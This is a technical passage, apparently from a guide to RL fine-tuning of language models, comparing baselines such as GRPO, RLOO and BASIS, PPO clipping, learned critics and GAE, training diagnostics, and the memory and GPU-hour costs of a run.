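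RLOO and GRPO have performed similarly. *What Broke & Why* tells developers to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". Li and colleagues found no consistent winner on mathematics. Over four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 57.0% and RLOO 54.6% when the model answered directly. When it could run Python code, GRPO averaged 45.6% and RLOO 45.9%. Both methods later collapsed in some of these runs, so the team looked for a better baseline than the mean.

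### Weighting responses by their gradients

The variance-minimising constant b* gives more weight to responses with a larger ‖S‖², which plain averages ignore. A cheap way to approximate it is to assume that longer responses have larger gradients. OPO, a method from 2025, therefore weights each reward by the response's length ℓ_i:

b = Σ_i ℓ_i r_i / Σ_i ℓ_i.

The assumption is doubtful, since Li and colleagues found the reverse tendency among responses to the same prompt.

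Their own method, the Optimal Token Baseline, estimates gradient size from the probabilities that the policy assigns while processing the response. For a token y_j, the squared length of the gradient at the model's output layer is

w_j = 1 − 2π(y_j) + Σ_v π(v)²,

where v runs over the vocabulary. A confident choice gives a value near 0 and a surprising one a value near 1 or above, with no extra backward pass. The method adds these values up to token t to get a running total W_{i,t} for each response, and uses it as the weight:

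b_t = Σ_i W_{i,t} r_i / Σ_i W_{i,t}.

In the four-message example, if all the totals are equal early on, the baseline is 3. If, later on, the message that scored 6 has three times the total of each of the others, the baseline rises to (1 + 2 + 3 + 18)/6 = 4. The advantage of that message's later tokens then falls from 3 to 2, and those of the other messages fall to −3, −2 and −1. Tokens in the same message can therefore get different advantages, but the differences reflect noise rather than which tokens earned the reward.

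Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with 16 responses per prompt and an automatic check as the reward. Averaging each method's best scores during training over four mathematics benchmarks gives:

| Baseline | Answering directly | Using Python |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean and division (GRPO) | 57.0% | 45.6% |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 54.6% | 45.9% |
| Length-weighted (OPO) | 60.1% | 48.1% |
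| Gradient-weighted, one value per response | 58.6% | 47.5% |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 61.5% | 58.4% |

With four responses per prompt, the token baseline performed about as well as with 32, and used 66% fewer tokens when the model answered directly and 68% fewer when it used Python. SimpleTIR's result qualifies the large lead with Python, since that method reached 54.5% just by filtering out invalid attempts. Length weighting also beat the gradient-weighted baseline with one value per response in both settings, despite its doubtful assumption. However, when the team added length weights to their own methods, training collapsed early.

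Li and colleagues let each response contribute to its own baseline, accepting a small bias that they compare to GRPO's. If response i holds a share q_i of the total weight, its advantage is (1 − q_i) times what it would be if the baseline left that response out. In GRPO's plain group mean, this factor is the same for all responses, so it doesn't change their relative advantages, but in the weighted mean it is smallest for responses with large gradients. With four responses the distortion could matter, and leaving each response out of its own weighted mean would avoid it with little extra computation. Nobody has yet shown that the method's gains carry over to a learned reward model.

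### Borrowing from other prompts

A group of eight responses uses eight generations to learn about one prompt. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates one response per prompt at each step and estimates the baseline from the other prompts in the batch. Unlike a batch mean, this estimate differs from prompt to prompt.

Before training, they sample many responses to each prompt from the reference policy and record the success rate p̂. At each training step they turn this into a forecast for the current policy,

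V̂ = p̂ e^(1/β) / (1 − p̂ + p̂ e^(1/β)),

which is the success rate of the policy that would maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence. Here β is only a dial that the method sets to fit the latest rewards. By about step 80 it had settled near 0.4, which turns an initial success rate of 20% into a forecast of 75%. The method then corrects each forecast using the rest of the batch:

b_i = V̂_i · (Σ_{j≠i} V̂_j r_j / σ̂_j²) / (Σ_{j≠i} V̂_j² / σ̂_j²),

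where σ̂_j² is the estimated reward variance for prompt j. If the other prompts succeed 10% more often than forecast, the baseline rises by 10%.

In a test with a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, the BASIS baseline had a squared error 69% lower than REINFORCE++'s. Its error was also lower than that of a group mean over eight responses. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with 512 responses per step. BASIS averaged 47.3% over seven benchmarks after 150 steps and 8.3 hours, while GRPO with groups of eight averaged 47.1% after 300 steps and 15.5 hours. With two other policy-update methods, BASIS scored 0.9 and 2.1 points lower than groups of eight.

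The saving is smaller than it looks. A step of BASIS takes about as long as a step of GRPO, so BASIS saved time by stopping at step 150, and Gong, Xu and colleagues compared it with the eight-response runs only at step 300. BASIS also needed 64 responses to every problem before training, or 1.1 million in total, about 14 times as many as it generated during training. Generating them took a few hours on the same four GPUs. The team put this overhead below 5% per experiment because many experiments shared the results, but a developer planning a single run would lose much of the seven hours saved.

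The BASIS paper also tests a learned reward model, trained on 5,000 preference pairs from HH. BASIS reached a higher training reward than REINFORCE and REINFORCE++ late in the run, but the paper doesn't report a comparison with group-based baselines. BASIS is less suited to such rewards because it multiplies each forecast by a common factor, which requires scores with a meaningful zero. Bradley–Terry scores have no such zero, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predicted preferences unchanged but change the weights.

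### How many responses per prompt

A larger group gives a more accurate baseline, but with diminishing returns. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard error of the leave-one-out mean is

√( p(1 − p) / (G − 1) ).

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that at p = 0.5, doubling G from 8 to 16 only reduces the error from 0.19 to 0.13, while a batch of fixed size covers half as many prompts. The effect on the gradient is smaller still. If reward and S are roughly unrelated, the error in the baseline adds a fraction 1/(G − 1) to the noise left when the baseline is the true mean, which is 100% at G = 2, 33% at G = 4, 14% at G = 8 and 7% at G = 16.

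Covering fewer prompts adds noise of its own, because different prompts pull the parameters in different directions. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, put both effects into one formula. With B prompts and G responses to each, the mean squared error of the RLOO gradient is

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, c₂ the noise between responses to one prompt when the baseline is exact, and c₃ the extra noise from estimating the baseline. For a fixed number of responses BG, the error is smallest at

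G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

The team estimated c₃/c₁ partway through training on five datasets. It was 7 for converting numbers between bases, 291 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 507 for DAPO-Math-17k, a varied set of competition problems. The best group sizes are therefore about 4, 18 and 24. Inserting their estimates into the formula gives the noise for other group sizes, relative to the best one:

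| G | Base conversion | DAPO-Math-17k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 2.88 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 5.20 | 1.04 |

On the competition problems, any group size from 8 to 64 gives noise within 6% of the minimum. On the narrow task, where the noise within each prompt is smaller relative to the differences between prompts, a group size of 64 gives more than five times the minimum noise.

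Since the best group size G changes during training, Gong, Ye and colleagues re-estimate it from a separate pilot sample at the start, at steps 25 and 50, and every 50 steps after that. Because c₁ is often tiny and underestimating it leads to enormous groups, their rule adds a margin for uncertainty to the estimated error of each candidate group size. This margin penalises large groups most when c₁ is poorly known. In 27 of 30 combinations of pilot sizes, the rule came closer to the minimum noise than two simpler rules did.

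The effect on the trained models is less clear. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with adaptive groups averaged 45.1% on ten mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for the best fixed size, G = 64. But G = 32 averaged 41.4%, below G = 16 (44.2%) and G = 64, although the formula predicts almost the same noise for all three. Differences of a few points between single runs may therefore be due to chance. On smaller tasks, with five runs each, the adaptive method generally did best, and it added 7–10% to training time.

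Extra responses may also repeat much of what the first few contribute. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, stacked the gradient contributions from each group during training on GSM8K and found that they spanned about two independent directions, whether the group had two, four or eight responses. The policy still learned faster with larger groups, which they attribute to a better estimate of the same few directions.

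For a first run, 8 responses per prompt is reasonable, and a narrow set of prompts may need only 4. Larger groups also add delay, which the noise formula leaves out. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the trainer must wait for the slowest response in each group before it can calculate any of the group's advantages.

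## Using PPO and a learned critic

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy several times on each batch of rollouts. It also trains a critic, a model that predicts the reward still to come, so that each token can have its own advantage. Developers can use either technique without the other. GRPO, for example, keeps the repeated updates but replaces the critic with the mean reward of a group of responses.

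### Reusing a batch of rollouts

REINFORCE takes one gradient step on a batch and then discards it, because its derivation assumes that the responses come from the current policy. This is wasteful when generating responses takes most of the compute. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in its agent-training runs. Taking another step on the same batch uses much less compute than generating a new one. Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, takes 16. The open Tülu 3 models used four at 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable.

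After the first step, the batch no longer represents the policy. Suppose the old policy opened its message to the landlord with "Could" 20% of the time, and an update has raised this to 26%. About 20% of the messages in the batch still open that way, so a plain average gives them too little weight. The remedy is to weight each token by the probability ratio

ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t),

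which is 1.3 here. The policy π_old is the one that generated the batch, not the reference policy. For a fixed prompt and fixed earlier tokens, any quantity f satisfies

Σ_v π(v) f(v) = Σ_v π_old(v) · [π(v) / π_old(v)] · f(v),

so the weighted average over old samples equals the average under the current policy. With the advantage in place of f, the objective becomes E_old[ρ_t A_t]. Since ∇ρ_t = ρ_t ∇log π = ρ_t s_t, its gradient is E_old[ρ_t A_t s_t], which is the ordinary policy gradient when ρ_t = 1.

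This correction is exact only for the choice of a single token. The update has also changed the probabilities of the other tokens, so a full correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens in the response. If each ratio in a 300-token response were 1.02, the product would be about 380, and one response could dominate the batch. PPO instead uses each token's own ratio, which introduces an error that stays small only while the policy remains close to π_old.

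### The clipped objective

PPO therefore removes the incentive to move far from π_old. For each token it maximises

min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ),

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A typical ε is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose "Could" has an advantage of 2. If its probability has risen from 20% to 22%, the ratio is 1.1, which is inside the range. Both terms equal 2.2, the gradient is 2.2 s_t, and the update makes the token more likely. If its probability has already reached 26%, the ratio is 1.3 and the terms are 2.6 and 2.4. PPO takes the smaller, 2.4, which is a constant, so the token contributes no gradient to the update.

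Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If updates for other tokens have cut the probability of "Could" to 14%, the ratio is 0.7, the unclipped term is 1.4 and the clipped term is 1.6. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

| Ratio | Advantage +2 | Advantage −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4, raises the probability | −1.6, no gradient |
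| 1.1 | 2.2, raises the probability | −2.2, lowers the probability |
| 1.3 | 2.4, no gradient | −2.6, lowers the probability |

A token's probability ratio can still leave the clipping range, because all tokens share the same parameters and the gradients of other tokens can change that ratio.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the ratio alone averaged −0.39, mainly because the policy ended up far worse than random on one task. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while penalising the KL divergence from π_old averaged at most 0.74.

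Clipping has no effect in a run that takes one gradient step per batch, because every ratio is 1 on the first step. According to Lambert, developers often run PPO and GRPO this way on language models and rely on the KL penalty to restrain the policy.

With more steps, clipping treats rare and common tokens unequally. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.1% reaches the limit at 0.12%, and one with a probability of 50% reaches it at 60%. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) tested the consequences by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems. The model could already solve these problems, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. PPO's reward rose and then collapsed. Training was stable when they limited the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio.

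### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

The critic predicts the future reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. V_t is its prediction just before token t. The critic is usually another copy of the language model with a layer that outputs one number at each token. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. In RLHF, it predicts the reward minus the KL penalties.

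The temporal-difference (TD) error compares successive predictions:

δ_t = r_t + γ V_{t+1} − V_t.

Here r_t is any reward that arrives with token t, V is zero after the last token, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If a token makes a good outcome more likely, an accurate critic's prediction rises and δ_t is positive.

A single TD error depends heavily on the critic being right. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding up the later errors too, with shrinking weights:

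A_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ, also between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 only δ_t remains, which has little noise but contains the critic's errors. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual future reward minus V_t (with γ = 1). The critic is then only a baseline, and the gradient is unbiased even if the critic's predictions are poor. Setting λ below 1 biases the gradient only when the critic is wrong, whereas setting γ below 1 biases it even with a perfect critic. Language-model training normally uses γ = 1, because the reward is for the response as a whole.

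### A reward spread over three tokens

Suppose the policy writes "Please fix this", each word is one token, and the reward model scores the response 2. Leave out the KL penalty and set γ = 1. The critic predicts 1.0 before the first token, 1.6 after "Please" and 1.2 after "fix". The TD errors are

- "Please": 0 + 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6
- "fix": 0 + 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4
- "this": 2 + 0 − 1.2 = 0.8

They add up to 1.0, the gap between the score and the critic's first prediction. The advantages follow by working backwards, with A_3 = 0.8, A_2 = −0.4 + λA_3 and A_1 = 0.6 + λA_2:

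| Method | "Please" | "fix" | "this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| λ = 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Group baseline of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At λ = 0, training makes "fix" less likely even though the response scored well, because the critic's prediction fell when that word appeared. This is useful if "fix" really was too blunt, but if the critic's prediction was wrong, the policy learns that error. At λ = 1, the word gets a positive advantage because the final score of 2 was higher than the prediction of 1.6.

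Each token's KL penalty is subtracted from the reward at that token. If the penalty for "fix" is 0.2, then at λ = 1 the advantages of "Please" and "fix" both fall by 0.2, but the advantage of "this", which comes later, doesn't change. Discounting would distort the credit by shrinking the final score for earlier tokens. With γ = 0.9, a final score of 2 would count as 1.62 for "Please" and 2 for "this".

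A value of λ that works for short responses can fail for long ones. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default, but in a 300-token response the weight of the last TD error in the first token's advantage is then 0.95^299, or about 0.0000002. The training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates. One solution is to set λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the response length and α is a constant. The weight is then about e^(−1/α) at any length, or 14% for α = 0.5. With responses of up to 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards at λ = 0.999888 than at λ = 1, so a search over only 0.9, 0.95 and 1 would miss the better value.

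### What a critic buys and costs

A critic can provide a baseline for each prompt with only one rollout per prompt. The batch can therefore cover more prompts, and the trainer doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in a group. The critic can also assign credit within a response. In mathematics experiments with models of up to 30 billion parameters, Qi and colleagues sampled one response per prompt and matched or beat a group baseline that used 16, with the same total number of rollouts.

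A learned critic is another large model to train and run, and it adds a new source of error. *Hista and Numca* reports that standard PPO critics degenerate towards a coarse group average, which a developer could get from RLOO without a second network. Liu, Obando Ceron and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, say that conventional critics often fail when rewards are sparse and responses are long. Shan, Zhong and colleagues, in *Bringing Value Models Back*, attribute part of the difficulty to one-shot value prediction, which limits what a critic can represent.

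Some failures come from the training recipe. Qi and colleagues found that an ordinary critic predicted values below 0 and above 1 for a pass-or-fail reward, and that restricting its output to between 0 and 1 stabilised training. They also trained the critic on the final reward instead of a target that included its own earlier predictions, and stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. Advantages should shrink as a policy approaches its best performance, but the division scales them back up and amplifies the remaining noise.

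To use the output restriction with a learned reward model, a developer would first have to limit the reward scores, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range. Limiting them changes what the policy optimises. The team's closest test to RLHF used open-ended prompts, with a language model scoring the responses against rubrics. Their critic-based method learned faster than the group baseline in that test, but the baseline eventually caught up.

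### Critics with information hidden from the policy

The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. The gradient stays unbiased at λ = 1 if, given the text so far, the extra information does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose. A reference answer and other responses to the same prompt meet this condition, but feedback on the rest of the same response does not.

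The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task, averaging two or three runs of each. The table shows how the rewards compared with those from a group mean:

| Task | Responses per prompt | Extra information | Ordinary critic | Privileged critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, a mixture of puzzles | 8 | Correct answer | Better | Better |
| CodeIO, predicting program inputs and outputs | 4 | The other three responses and their rewards | Slightly worse | Better |
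| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | Solved grid | Worse | Better |

The privileged critic beat the ordinary critic by the most in Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid without the solution means solving much of the puzzle. It also beat the ordinary critic on Reasoning Gym with one response per prompt, so there was no group of responses to average.

The comparison matched the number of rollouts but not the computing power. Every grouped run with a critic used 16 more GPUs than the matching group-mean run (32 instead of 16 for Reasoning Gym, 40 instead of 24 for CodeIO and 48 instead of 32 for Sudoku). A developer could use the extra GPUs to generate more rollouts for the group mean instead, and the experiments do not show which would do better.

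The team also tested TETHER, which mixes the two baselines:

b_t = (1 − w) · (leave-one-out mean) + w · V_t.

The weight w starts at 0, so early updates do not depend on an untrained critic. After each batch, the method estimates which w would have best predicted the rewards and moves w towards that value for the next batch. If the other responses' rewards average 0.5, the critic predicts 0.8 and w is 0.4, the baseline is 0.62. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and formal mathematical proofs, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku.

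All these tasks had automatic pass-or-fail rewards. An open-ended prompt has no correct answer to give the critic, so the CodeIO version, which uses only other responses and their scores, is the most relevant to RLHF. Better predictions from the critic also don't guarantee a better policy. When Qi and colleagues gave the critic the scoring rubric, its predictions improved but the policy did not.

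### Signs of an unstable run

The average reward often reveals a problem late. Five other quantities help to locate it:

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | A sudden jump, or a steady climb while the reward stays flat | Updates too large, or β too small |
| Clip fraction, the share of tokens with ratios outside the clip range | Above zero on the first step of a batch | The generating and training software disagree about token probabilities |
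| Clip fraction | Rising over the run | Too many steps per batch, or too high a learning rate |
| Entropy, the spread of the policy's token probabilities | A fall to near zero | The policy writes almost the same response every time |
| Entropy | A sharp rise | The text is becoming incoherent |
| Critic error | No better than predicting a constant | An undertrained critic, or one that lags behind the policy |
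| Response length | Many responses at the limit, or a collapse to a few words | The reward or the loss favours a particular length |

The KL divergence from π_ref measures the policy's total drift, and the KL divergence from π_old measures how far the policy has moved since it generated the batch, so both are worth plotting.

The clip fraction is defined either as the share of tokens whose ratio is outside the clipping range or as the share whose gradient is zero because of clipping. The first definition overstates how many tokens have dropped out of the update, because a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 0.7 is outside the range but still has a gradient. Lambert describes the first, though the book's sample code uses the second. The clip fraction can be above zero on the first step because generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities from identical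 parameters. A common remedy is to multiply each token's loss by the ratio between the two probabilities, capped at a value such as 2.

Entropy is the average of −log π over the policy's choices. With two possible messages, it is 0.69 nats if the policy picks each half the time, 0.33 if it picks one 90% of the time, and 0.06 if it picks one 99% of the time. When entropy is near zero, sampling more responses gives little to compare because they are nearly all the same. PPO implementations can add a small entropy bonus to slow the fall in entropy during training.

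The usual measure of critic error is explained variance,

1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R),

where R is the observed reward. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant, and negative for worse ones. Qi and colleagues saw it rise almost to 1 while training was unstable, because they were measuring it against a target that contained the critic's own earlier predictions. A high value against real rewards can also mislead in RLHF, because a critic can score well just by recognising which prompts get high scores. A better test is to sample several responses to some prompts and check whether the critic predicts their rewards better than the leave-one-out mean does.

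Most systems cut off generation at a fixed length, and a reward model trained on finished answers can score truncated ones unpredictably. Lambert recommends scoring only responses that end properly and penalising the rest. The loss can also favour long responses. If it averages over the tokens in each response, each token of a bad 600-token answer is penalised half as much as each token of an equally bad 300-token answer. Dividing by a fixed number of tokens avoids this. Very short replies can also signal a problem.

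All five quantities can look normal while human-judged quality falls, so they do not replace checks on the responses themselves.

### When to choose a critic

Bias and noise respond differently to batch size: a larger batch averages out noise but leaves bias unchanged. Wei and colleagues describe an estimator by c, the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true gradient, and ν, its variance divided by the squared length of its average gradient. With B rollouts in a batch, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

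c / √(1 + ν/B).

Suppose a critic with λ below 1 has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while an unbiased group baseline has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 rollouts, the critic's estimate is better aligned, at 0.57 against 0.30. The two are equally aligned at 1,500 rollouts, and at 10,000 the group baseline's estimate is better aligned, at 0.95 against 0.80.

The team's training runs broadly followed this pattern. In mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 rollouts. At 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO tied with or beat every version of PPO. On command-line tasks with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512 rollouts. PPO with 128 rollouts per batch matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048, the methods tied, but GRPO used 18–29% less compute.

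These comparisons give PPO somewhat of an advantage, because its critics had privileged information and were trained before the main run. The command-line comparison also used only one training run per setting. Both language-model tasks used automatic rewards, so the batch size at which GRPO catches up with PPO may differ with a learned reward model.

For ordinary RLHF, with responses of a few hundred tokens and batches of about a thousand rollouts, a group baseline is the better default. A critic is worth trying when rollouts are long and take a lot of compute, when batches must be small, or when the policy can answer each prompt only once, as in a live conversation. A developer who uses a critic should train it before the first policy update, keep λ close to 1, and switch to the group baseline if the critic predicts rewards no better than the mean reward of other responses to the same prompt.

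## Working out what an optimisation run costs

The cost of a run depends mainly on the size of the models, the number of tokens the policy generates, and how fast the hardware generates and processes them. The worked example uses 512 prompts per step, G = 8 responses per prompt, 1,000 tokens per response, and models with 8 billion parameters each.

### Memory for four models

PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. A frozen model needs only its weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format. According to *ZeRO* (2019), a model being trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, needs 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks the same total into 2 bytes for the weights, 2 for their gradients, 4 for a more precise copy of the weights, and 8 for two running averages that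 Adam keeps.

| Model | State | Bytes per parameter | Memory at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | 16 | 128 GB |
| Critic | Trained | 16 | 128 GB |
| Reference policy | Frozen | 2 | 16 GB |
| Reward model | Frozen | 2 | 16 GB |
| All four (PPO) | | 36 | 288 GB |
| Without the critic | | 20 | 160 GB |

Dropping the critic saves 128 GB, or 44% of the run's memory, which agrees with the estimate of close to half in *What Broke & Why*. Counting only the weights leaves out most of this saving. In *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives about 14 GB for each of four 7-billion-parameter models, which makes the critic look like a quarter of the total.

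The frozen models only need to be on the GPU while the trainer calculates rewards and reference log-probabilities. It does this once per batch and stores the results, so it can move both models to CPU memory before updating the policy. A run without a KL penalty doesn't need the reference policy.

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a model must keep for its backward pass. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, measured how much memory these add by training a 4-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs, with and without updates to the critic. Freezing the critic should save 14 bytes per parameter, or 7.0 GB per GPU. Peak memory fell by 9.4 GB per GPU, because the critic's backward pass also held about 2.4 GB of activations.

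### Operations in one step

A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. An update takes about 6, because the backward pass needs another 4 to calculate gradients for the weights and activations. The example has 512 × 8 × 1,000 = 4.1 million tokens per step, so one operation per parameter per token comes to 3.3 × 10^16 operations per step.

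| Stage | Operations per parameter per token | Operations per step |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the responses | 2 | 0.66 × 10^17 |
| Scoring them with the reward model | 2 | 0.66 × 10^17 |
| Running the reference policy | 2 | 0.66 × 10^17 |
| Updating the policy | 6 | 1.97 × 10^17 |
| **Step without a critic** | **12** | **3.9 × 10^17** |
| Running the critic | 2 | 0.66 × 10^17 |
| Updating the critic | 6 | 1.97 × 10^17 |
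| **PPO step** | **20** | **6.6 × 10^17** |

This count leaves out several things:

- Prompts add tokens to every stage. A 1,000-token prompt would double the work of scoring and updating.
- Attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, takes more work as responses grow. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, it adds about 2% to a forward pass at 1,000 tokens and about 26% at 16,000.
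- Many trainers run the policy once more over the finished responses, to get old log-probabilities that match the training software. This adds 2 operations per parameter per token.
- To save memory, trainers often discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which raises an update from 6 operations to 8.
- Going over each batch four times instead of once adds 18 operations, which brings the critic-free step to 9.8 × 10^17.

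Evaluation, failed runs and communication between GPUs also take time. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the number of operations depends on the parameters in use, but the memory needed depends on all of them.

### Why generation takes so long

Generation accounts for 17% of the operations in the critic-free step and 10% in the PPO step. But *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing an open-source training system, reports that inference often takes over 90% of the running time because models have to write thousands of tokens.

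Generation is slow because the policy produces one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU has to read all the policy's weights from memory, which is 16 GB in the example. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.04 milliseconds at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a GPU generating a single response spends over 99% of its time reading weights. Updates don't have this problem, because all the tokens already exist and the GPU can process thousands of them each time it reads the weights.

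When a GPU generates many responses at once, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them. In the example, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading once a GPU handles about 120 responses at a time. *ReaL* (2024), which describes another training system, reports that GRPO's groups made the batch eight times larger, so speed was limited less by memory and more by arithmetic.

Long responses undo part of this gain. The GPU keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token and must read that cache again for each new one. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so the caches for 15 responses of 8,000 tokens are together about as large as the weights. Long responses also slow the attention computation in the update. When Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H200 GPUs, raising the cap on response length from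 about 1,000 tokens to about 8,000 increased the time per step from 16 seconds to 226. Each step took 14 times as long, for at most eight times as many tokens.

The slowest responses add further delay because an ordinary trainer waits for the whole batch to finish. *DARTS* (2026) found that the longest response to a prompt can be more than ten times the average length for that prompt. A 10,000-token response from the example policy would take at least 48 seconds on one H100, even with no other responses left to generate. *ReaL* reports that, for this reason, throughput for a small model levels off as GPUs are added.

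The measured share of a run's time spent generating responses varies widely. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) quotes earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%, and adds two of its own. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives timings for a short first stage of reinforcement learning and a much longer second one. *TAILROLL* (2026) tests a scheduling method for slow responses.

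| Run | Generation's share of step time |
|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, PPO | 31% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 8 billion parameters, first stage | 37% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 8 billion parameters, second stage | 81% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, second stage | 87% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, ordinary responses | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, long reasoning | 58% |
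| *TAILROLL*, 14 billion parameters, cap of about 16,000 tokens, before the new scheduling | 62% |

In the second stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, the larger model's responses averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time. The low figure from Li, Li and colleagues partly reflects their critic, which took a third of the step time. The hardware and software also differ between these runs, so a developer should treat 90% as typical of long reasoning rather than of all RLHF.

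### From operations to GPU-hours

The stages of the critic-free step other than generation take 10 operations per parameter per token, or 3.3 × 10^17 in total. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) achieved about 4.5 × 10^14 operations per second on each GPU when training models of 6.9 billion parameters, so 4 × 10^14 is a reasonable assumption for well-tuned software on recent hardware. At that speed, these stages take 820 GPU-seconds per step, or 228 GPU-hours over 1,000 steps.

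If generation takes a share g of the running time, the whole run takes 228 / (1 − g) GPU-hours. At g = 0.9, that is about 2,300 GPU-hours, which would cost about $4,000 at the $1.75 per GPU-hour that *Alignment Pretraining* assumes.

| Generation's share | Total GPU-hours for 1,000 steps | Tokens generated per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 460 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 1,140 | 1,250 |
| 90% | 2,280 | 560 |

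The last column gives the generation speed that each share implies. A 90% share implies 560 tokens per second, but a good inference engine should generate 1,000-token responses much faster than that, so 90% is pessimistic for this example.

The assumed speed outside generation is optimistic, however. Li, Li and colleagues' policy update took 160 seconds for about 3.9 million tokens on eight A100 GPUs, an older type, which is only 0.7 × 10^14 useful operations per second per GPU. Adapting their measured step to the example gives a second estimate of about 2,200 GPU-hours, with generation taking 39%. The adjustments are removing the critic, adding forward passes for the reward model and reference policy, and scaling up for twice the parameters and slightly more tokens.

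Both estimates are close to 2,300 GPU-hours, but in one, nearly all the waste is in generation, while in the other, tuning the updates would save more. A developer can find out which estimate applies by timing each stage over a few dozen steps.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much compute a critic adds. The critic adds 67% to the operations in the example, but only about 180 GPU-hours, or 8%, to the run if generation takes 2,050 GPU-hours. In Li, Li and colleagues' measured run, the critic's predictions and updates took 189 of the 582 seconds per step. Freezing the critic reduced the compute for 300 steps from 388 to 281 GPU-hours.

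### When the reward model writes before scoring

A conventional reward model processes the whole response in one forward pass. In the example, scoring this way takes 164 GPU-seconds per step, or about 46 GPU-hours over the run. Some reward models instead generate written reasoning before giving a score, which makes scoring another generation task.

If a reasoning reward model of the same size writes 500 tokens about each response, it adds 2 million generated tokens per step. The extra arithmetic is small, about 8% of the critic-free step, but at 560 tokens per second, generating those tokens adds roughly 1,000 GPU-hours to the run. The total rises from 2,300 to 3,300 GPU-hours, and scoring takes more than 20 times as many GPU-hours as before. At 5,000 tokens per second, the extra generation would take about 114 GPU-hours. At either speed, generation time rises by half.

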